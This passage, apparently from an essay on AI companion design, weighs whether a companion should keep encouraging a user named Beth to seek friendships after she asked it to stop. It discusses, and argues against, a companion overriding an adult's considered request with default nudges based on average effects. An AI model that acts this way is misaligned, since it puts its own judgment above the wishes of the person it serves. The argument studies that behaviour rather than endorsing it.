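Not discouraging outside relationships is compatible with her request. Encouraging them only for isolated users probably is too, since she has colleagues and shows no distress, although someone who was withdrawing from everyone might well make the same request. Encouraging them for all users by default conflicts with it. If the companion keeps encouraging her, it overrides the clear answer of an adult who has considered the matter, because of average effects that may not apply to her.

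A defender of the default could reply that Beth may think differently in a year, and that if a company lets every user switch the suggestions off, the users who need them most will stop getting them. This has some force, and might justify having the companion ask her once more after several months, or speak up if she mentions that she has left her job and sees nobody, but it doesn't justify a nightly reminder.

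Beth's request is also narrower than it seems. She asked the companion not to mention friends, which still lets it admit when it doesn't know something. Suppose she writes that her brother has cheated her out of their mother's money, and that she is going to tell him tonight never to contact her again. The companion can ask whether she has read the will without mentioning her friends.
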